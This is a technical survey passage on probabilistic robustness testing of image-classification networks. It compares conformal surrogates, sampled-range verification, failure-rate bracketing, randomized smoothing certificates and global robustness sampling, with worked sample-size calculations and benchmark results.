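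Large outputs create another difficulty. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* reports that the network produces 8,294,400 scores for each street scene in the CamVid collection. With 4,000 samples in the first batch, each score in a later sample has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exceeding the largest deviation seen so far for that score. Every new sample will therefore have roughly 2,000 scores outside their earlier ranges. The worst of these determines the factor by which all 8.3 million sides of the box have to stretch.

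### What a surrogate adds

The tester can fix this by putting the box around the errors of a surrogate instead of around the raw scores. A surrogate is a simpler model whose possible outputs the tester can compute in full. As with DeepPAC's band, a poor surrogate loosens the result, but the guarantee still holds.

Hashemi and colleagues use their clipping block as the surrogate. To handle millions of scores, they first reduce the outputs to the few directions in which the outputs vary most. The final region gives a range of scores for each class at each pixel. They call a pixel robust if the range for the network's chosen class lies entirely above the range for every other class. They define "robust" to cover every perturbation in the set, but the certificate covers only a random one, with probability at least 1 − ε.

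It is harder to say how much the surrogate tightens the result. Hashemi and colleagues compared it with the naive box on a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs, using 200,000 samples to set the limit. In a million new tests, 13 outputs fell outside the naive box and 12 fell outside the surrogate's region. They plot the regions to show that the surrogate's fits better, but don't give a ratio of the sizes. On Cityscapes the two methods were about equal, and the main results there use the naive box.

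They did measure the remaining slack in one case. For a CamVid image with about 41,000 darkened pixels, they drew a million perturbations and compared the observed range of each score with its certified range. Summed over all scores, the observed ranges were 53% as wide as the certified ones. This shows that the certified region isn't extremely loose, but it doesn't compare the surrogate with the naive box.

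In the same test, about three outputs in a million fell outside the certified ranges. The certificate allows 1,000 in a million, so by this measure the region is quite conservative. With the settings Hashemi and colleagues used, the surrogate's errors should exceed their limits in about 250 cases per million on average. Most of those outputs must still have stayed inside the final ranges, because adding the box to the surrogate's region leaves extra room. Hashemi and colleagues nonetheless take it as a promising sign that any outputs fell outside, because a very loose region would contain them all.

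The surrogate method nevertheless produced results on the networks for CamVid, lung X-rays and retinal scans, while α,β-CROWN and an earlier version of the verifier NNV both ran out of memory on the same machine. For the X-rays, the surrogate method took as little as 5.6 minutes per image on average.

### Conformal regions in NNV3

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, have since built the approach into a general verification toolbox. They tested it on TinyYOLO, a small network that finds objects in images. The tool first searches at random for a counterexample, then trains a surrogate and uses fresh samples to bound the surrogate's errors. They randomly chose three of the benchmark's 72 safety properties, and all three passed at a radius of 1/255, each in about two minutes or less.

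Each property took 9,230 samples for an error rate of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.9%. A tester who counts errors and allows one needs the same number. As with DeepPAC, a network that passes would also pass the simpler counting test on the same samples.

The region's main advantage is that a tester can reuse it to answer several questions about the same outputs, such as which pixels are stable and which classes might replace the others. NNV3 represents the region in the same form as the sets that its formal methods compute, so its existing tools can check either kind. Tumlin and colleagues note that a sampled region may leave out the outputs of some inputs, and that any analysis using such a region gives a probabilistic result. They present the three runs as a demonstration of feasibility, and three properties could not support a stronger claim.

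### Giving a verifier sampled ranges

Samples can also help analyze the inside of a network. Linear relaxation, a common technique in formal verification, replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it above and below. If a unit's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). Its largest error is −lu/(u − l), so a wider input range gives a looser bound.

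Suppose a hidden unit's input is the linear margin with 784 equal weights. At a radius of 0.1, that input can range from −70.6 to 86.2, and the upper line can be off by as much as 38.8. In 688 random samples, the input typically ranges only from about 2.8 to 12.8. If the verifier uses the sampled range, it can treat the unit as always on, which removes the error.

Work from 2025 combines sampling and linear relaxation in this way. The result is no longer a proof, because a sampled range doesn't cover the whole ball. In the example, the worst corner turns the unit off. A tester can still get a probabilistic guarantee by fixing all the ranges after one batch of samples, then drawing a second batch and counting how often any unit leaves its range. If none does in 688 samples, then with 99.9% confidence at most 1% of perturbations push a unit out of its range, and the verifier's bound is correct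 for the rest.

This method, too, can't pass a ball that fails the zero-error test on the same samples. It is appealing because it may pass balls that a formal verifier leaves undecided, while the verifier still considers how the whole network responds to unsampled perturbations. Whether its answer can be trusted for those perturbations depends on how much the hidden units change outside their sampled ranges.

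### Bracketing the failure probability

The probabilistic hulls proposed in 2026 give lower and upper limits on the failure probability. A simple way to get such limits is to divide the ball into small cells and run a verifier on each. The cells where it proves the network wrong throughout give the lower limit, and adding the cells it can't decide gives the upper limit.

If we divide the square for the two-pixel classifier at r = 0.11 into 22 × 22 cells, the classifier is wrong everywhere in one of the 484 cells and in parts of two others, so the error rate is between 0.21% and 0.62%. With 220 × 220 cells, the limits narrow to 0.39% and 0.43%, and the true value is 0.41%. This method uses no random sampling, so there is no δ, and we can use the upper limit to show that errors are rare without a huge number of samples.

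The difficulty is the number of cells. Cutting each pixel's range in half gives four cells for two pixels but about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST image. A practical method therefore has to leave most of the ball in large pieces, and its success depends on how many of those pieces a verifier can decide.

| Approach | What the tester gets | Extra assumption or requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level splitting | An estimate of very low error rates | The small steps must reach all important failures | Found counterexamples for all 172 properties, 8 of which plain sampling missed |
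| Fitted normal curve or estimated Chernoff–Cramér bound | An error rate or bound calculated from a few hundred samples | The samples must represent rare, large losses | A hidden fault makes the fitted rate 1,600 times too low |
| Conformal surrogate | A region that misses at most a share ε of outputs, with confidence 1 − δ | None beyond fair sampling, but a poor surrogate gives a useless region | Three TinyYOLO properties passed, with 9,230 samples each |
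| Verifier with sampled ranges | A bound that holds except on a share ε of inputs, with confidence 1 − δ | Access to the network's internals, and fresh samples to check the ranges | The relaxation error at one unit falls from 38.8 to zero |
| Verifier with bracketing | Certain lower and upper limits on the error rate | Access to the network's internals, and few enough cells to check | Between 0.21% and 0.62% for two pixels, with 484 cells |

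## Where is counting right and wrong answers still enough?

Counting right and wrong answers may be enough for a tester who only wants to put an upper bound on the failure rate under known noise. Unless the tester assumes something about the network, using its scores can't do much better than counting. Most methods that use the scores also need something extra, such as access to the network's internals or an assumption about unsampled failures.

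### Why scores can't beat a count for free

Suppose a method runs a network N times, uses every score, and certifies error rates of at most 1% with δ = 0.001. We apply it to a network that makes no errors in the ball. We then divide the ball into a vast number of tiny cells, pick just over 1% of them at random, and alter the network to fail inside those cells and behave as before everywhere else.

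All N runs miss the altered cells with probability about 0.99^N. When they do, the method gets the same scores as it would from the perfect network, so it must give the same answer. A method that always certifies the perfect network therefore also certifies the faulty one about 0.99^N of the time. Getting this below 0.001 takes at least 688 runs, or 619 if the method certifies the perfect network only half of the time. Choosing the samples cleverly doesn't help, because the altered cells could be anywhere.

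Real networks probably don't fail in tiny, scattered regions, and a tester willing to assume this can learn more from the scores. But the zero-error test already reaches the limit of 688 without that assumption.

Counting also works when there is no margin to record. Zhao lists a 2024 study of text-to-image generators that altered characters in a prompt and compared the images generated before and after. These generators have no score for a "correct class", but a tester can still count how often the images change too much.

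### The case for a failure rate

Zhao divides research on robustness into four questions. Three concern extremes: whether an adversarial example exists, how large a ball is free of them, and which one causes the greatest loss. The fourth is what proportion of perturbations cause a failure. Zhao argues that checking the extreme cases is often unnecessary for large models in benign environments, because keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough.

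A failure rate is also useful for checking whether a whole system meets the limits in safety standards, because an engineer can combine it with the failure rates of other parts. A worst-case radius can't be used in that calculation.

Failure rates can also help compare ordinary image networks. These networks almost always have adversarial examples at the radii people test, so checking only whether one exists gives the same result for nearly all of them.

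### Do networks trained against attacks also do well in noise?

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks trained in different ways on seven datasets. They added random noise to the test images that each network classified correctly and counted how often its answer stayed correct. One measure averages this rate over the images. The other, ProbAcc, is the share of images whose error rate stays below a threshold such as 1%.

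The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attack column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The noise is uniform. "Adversarial training" means training on the worst perturbations that PGD finds, and AT-PR is a variant that looks for the widest region of errors instead. The last two columns give the noise result multiplied by the clean accuracy, which estimates the share of all test images that the network gets right in noise.

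| Training | Clean | Attack | Noise, r = 0.03 | Noise, r = 0.12 | All images, r = 0.03 | All images, r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | – | 99.4% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

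By the benchmark's own measure, networks trained against attacks do very well in noise, better than networks trained on noise. But training on uniform noise leaves accuracy under attack at zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise.

But the measure leaves out every image that the network gets wrong to begin with, and the adversarially trained network gets far more wrong. In the last two columns, even the ordinary network beats it by about nine points at r = 0.03, the size of perturbation used in training. At r = 0.12, adversarial training is far ahead of ordinary training but only level with training on Gaussian noise. The calculation ignores images that noise corrects, which should be few. Adversarial training also took 30 seconds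 per pass through the data instead of 3.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues deliberately left misclassified images out of ProbAcc. They corrected earlier code that included them, arguing that consistently misclassifying an image isn't robustness. That objection is fair, but counting those images as failures would also address it. With a 1% threshold and r = 0.03, ProbAcc would then be about 89% for training on uniform noise, 85% for ordinary training and 82% for adversarial training.

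Whether adversarial training helps under noise depends on how strong the noise is and how much clean accuracy the user can give up, and counting right and wrong answers can settle both.

### Training for the failure rate

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to improve the failure rate directly. They count a failure whenever the margin is zero or negative, and prove an upper limit on how often that happens. They express the limit through the distance between two probability distributions, but the terms cancel to leave something much simpler:

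error rate ≤ (average loss in the noise) / (smallest loss at any error).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When the network is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore limits the error rate to about 10%. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which is very general and usually loose. The loss is useful for training because it is smooth, unlike a count of errors, but counting is still the better way to measure the result.

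PAT trains on adversarial examples found by a partly random search and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme ones. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 80.6% of its answers stayed correct at the strongest noise tested, against 77.0% for standard adversarial training, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, against 45.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PAT raised accuracy under noise from 46.9% to 59.8% and lowered accuracy under attack from 22.5% to 17.5%. A developer who ranked these networks by worst-case robustness would pick the less accurate one for a setting with random noise but no attacker.

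The reason PAT works is less clear. With the paper's example weighting constant of 0.001, an adversarial example whose loss is higher by 5 gets only 0.5% less weight. Removing the weights lowered one network's noise result from 67.1% to 64.0% but made no difference to another's, so variation between training runs may explain much of the effect. The paper also proves that, with enough samples per image and the full weights, the method approaches ordinary training on random noise, but its main comparison doesn't include a network trained that way.

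### Turning a count into a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from the same kind of count, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier that takes a vote of the original network's answers on many noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much.

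Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much an attacker can change the share of votes for a class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the network answers A for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel. An attacker shifts the image by a perturbation u of Euclidean length D. The tester knows only p about the network, so the guarantee has to hold for whichever network with that value of p would lose the most votes.

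The worst network answers B at the points whose probability the shift raises most, relative to the original noise. Those points lie farthest in the direction of u, so the network answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u and B on the other.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension:

1. Let t be the distance from the original image to the boundary. The share of noisy copies on the A side is Φ(t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z.
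2. This share has to equal p, so t = σΦ⁻¹(p).
3. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by D, and the share of A answers becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).
4. A keeps its majority as long as that share is above one half, which means that D < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The certified radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and a small first batch of noisy copies suggests class A. The tester draws 688 new copies, and the network answers A for all of them. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99, so R is at least 0.25 × 2.326, or 0.58, and no perturbation shorter than that can change the majority answer.

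This is the same expression as the distance to the nearest error for a linear margin, because the worst network has a flat boundary. But for the vote, it is a lower bound whatever the shape of the original network's boundary.

The radius is Euclidean, so it allows large changes to a few pixels but only small ones to many. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.58 allows a change of about 2.7 grey levels for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 for an ImageNet image. The number of noisy copies needed also grows quickly with the radius. With σ fixed, certifying 2.33σ takes 688 copies without an error, while 4σ takes about 218,000.

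On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, which took 110 seconds. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67% of test images, and both correct and certified at that radius on 49%. For a radius of 3, the best classifier was correct on 44%, and both correct and certified on 12%. The original network had to be trained on noisy images, and every prediction also required a vote over noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images.

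### What more information buys

The critics' complaint that counting discards information has a precise form. Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from p alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some network with the same p and a flat boundary would lose the vote. To certify a larger radius, a tester has to learn something that rules this network out.

The cheapest addition is to record which wrong answers occur. With more than two classes, the tester can use the share p₂ of the runner-up class, and the radius becomes

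(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

which *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also gives as the tighter formula. If the network answers correctly for 70% of copies and no wrong class gets more than 10%, the radius grows from 0.52σ to 0.90σ. This still needs only labels, but a record of right and wrong isn't enough.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) adds the gradient of the vote share, which is how quickly the share changes as the image moves in each direction. The method estimates the gradient from the noise in each copy and the label the network gave that copy. The extra information is which noise led to errors, so the method doesn't need the network's scores.

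Their formula gives the largest gain in Euclidean radius when the gradient is zero, because the worst-case network consistent with a plain count would have a steep gradient. With a zero gradient, the radius can grow from 2.33σ to 2.58σ, or 11%, if p is 0.99, and from 0.52σ to 0.98σ if p is 0.7. The gain is therefore smallest for images that already have a large certified radius.

Mohapatra and colleagues found only marginal gains in Euclidean radius. The gains were much larger when the attacker could change only the red channel, or when they measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). Smoothing with uniform noise still did better for the L1 norm. For the L-infinity norm, the gain was small even with 4 million samples per image.

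The main difficulty is estimating the gradient. Estimating all of it would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate only its size, using 200,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the gradient and reports "relatively modest improvements". It calls this a "meaningful negative result" because its bounds are tight, so a better proof can't get much more out of the same information.

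Using the distribution of the classifier's scores can also improve guarantees. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* does this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certifies how confident the smoothed classifier remains, not just which class it picks. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* extends smoothing to arbitrary noise distributions by measuring how far a perturbation can move the distribution, and reports improvements in either computing time or certified robustness.

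Unlike a curve fitted to an ordinary network's scores, these certificates need no guess about unseen failures. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes the vote share smooth, however irregular the network is, so a tester can draw conclusions about nearby images.

### Counting inputs instead of perturbations

Counting can also support a claim about worst-case robustness if each trial is a worst-case check. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw inputs from the data distribution and run a local check on each one to find the distance to the nearest input with a different label. They record this distance along with the network's confidence in its answer.

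They then look for pairs of thresholds with no counterexample in the sample. For instance, the sample might contain no input with confidence above 90% that has a differently labeled point within distance 0.02. The guarantee limits how often a new input with that much confidence would break the rule, and it holds for all pairs of thresholds at once.

To cover every pair, the sample must include at least one point from every set of counterexamples whose probability is at least ε. Such a sample is called an ε-net. The sample size needed depends on ε, δ and the VC dimension, which measures how complicated the sets are. Each set here contains the inputs with a distance below one threshold and a confidence above another, so the dimension is 2. The number of pixels or classes and the size of the network don't affect the sample size needed.

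The formula requires 989,534 inputs with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, and 31,635 with ε = 0.0025. The limit on the rate of counterexamples among confident inputs is weaker than ε, because confident inputs may be rare. Blohm and colleagues divide ε by the smallest share of confident inputs they allow, which gives limits of 1% and 5%.

Most of the larger sample is needed to cover all the pairs. For one pair chosen beforehand, 459 confident inputs without a counterexample would establish the 1% limit with 99% confidence.

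The result also depends on the local check. If the check uses PGD instead of a formal verifier, the guarantee covers only what this attack will find on new inputs. Blohm and colleagues used PGD to test a network with 9.5 million parameters, and each run took about five hours after adversarial training.

On held-out test images, 211 of 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 probably failed because Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million independent images and instead added Gaussian noise to a limited set of validation images. They provide a correction for sampling from the wrong distribution, but it greatly weakens the guarantee. If the probabilities the two distributions assign differ by up to 0.001, the 1% limit rises to 12%. If they differ by up to 0.005, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

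In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make up for the shortage of images by writing a program that generates new ones. They then count the images whose error rate in random noise exceeds a threshold. They want to estimate the share of such images to within ε, not just show that it is small, so plain counting would need a sample that grows with 1/ε² and many perturbations of every image. To reduce the sampling, they fit a normal curve to the margins around each image and correct the results with multi-level splitting, so their estimates depend on the assumptions behind both methods.
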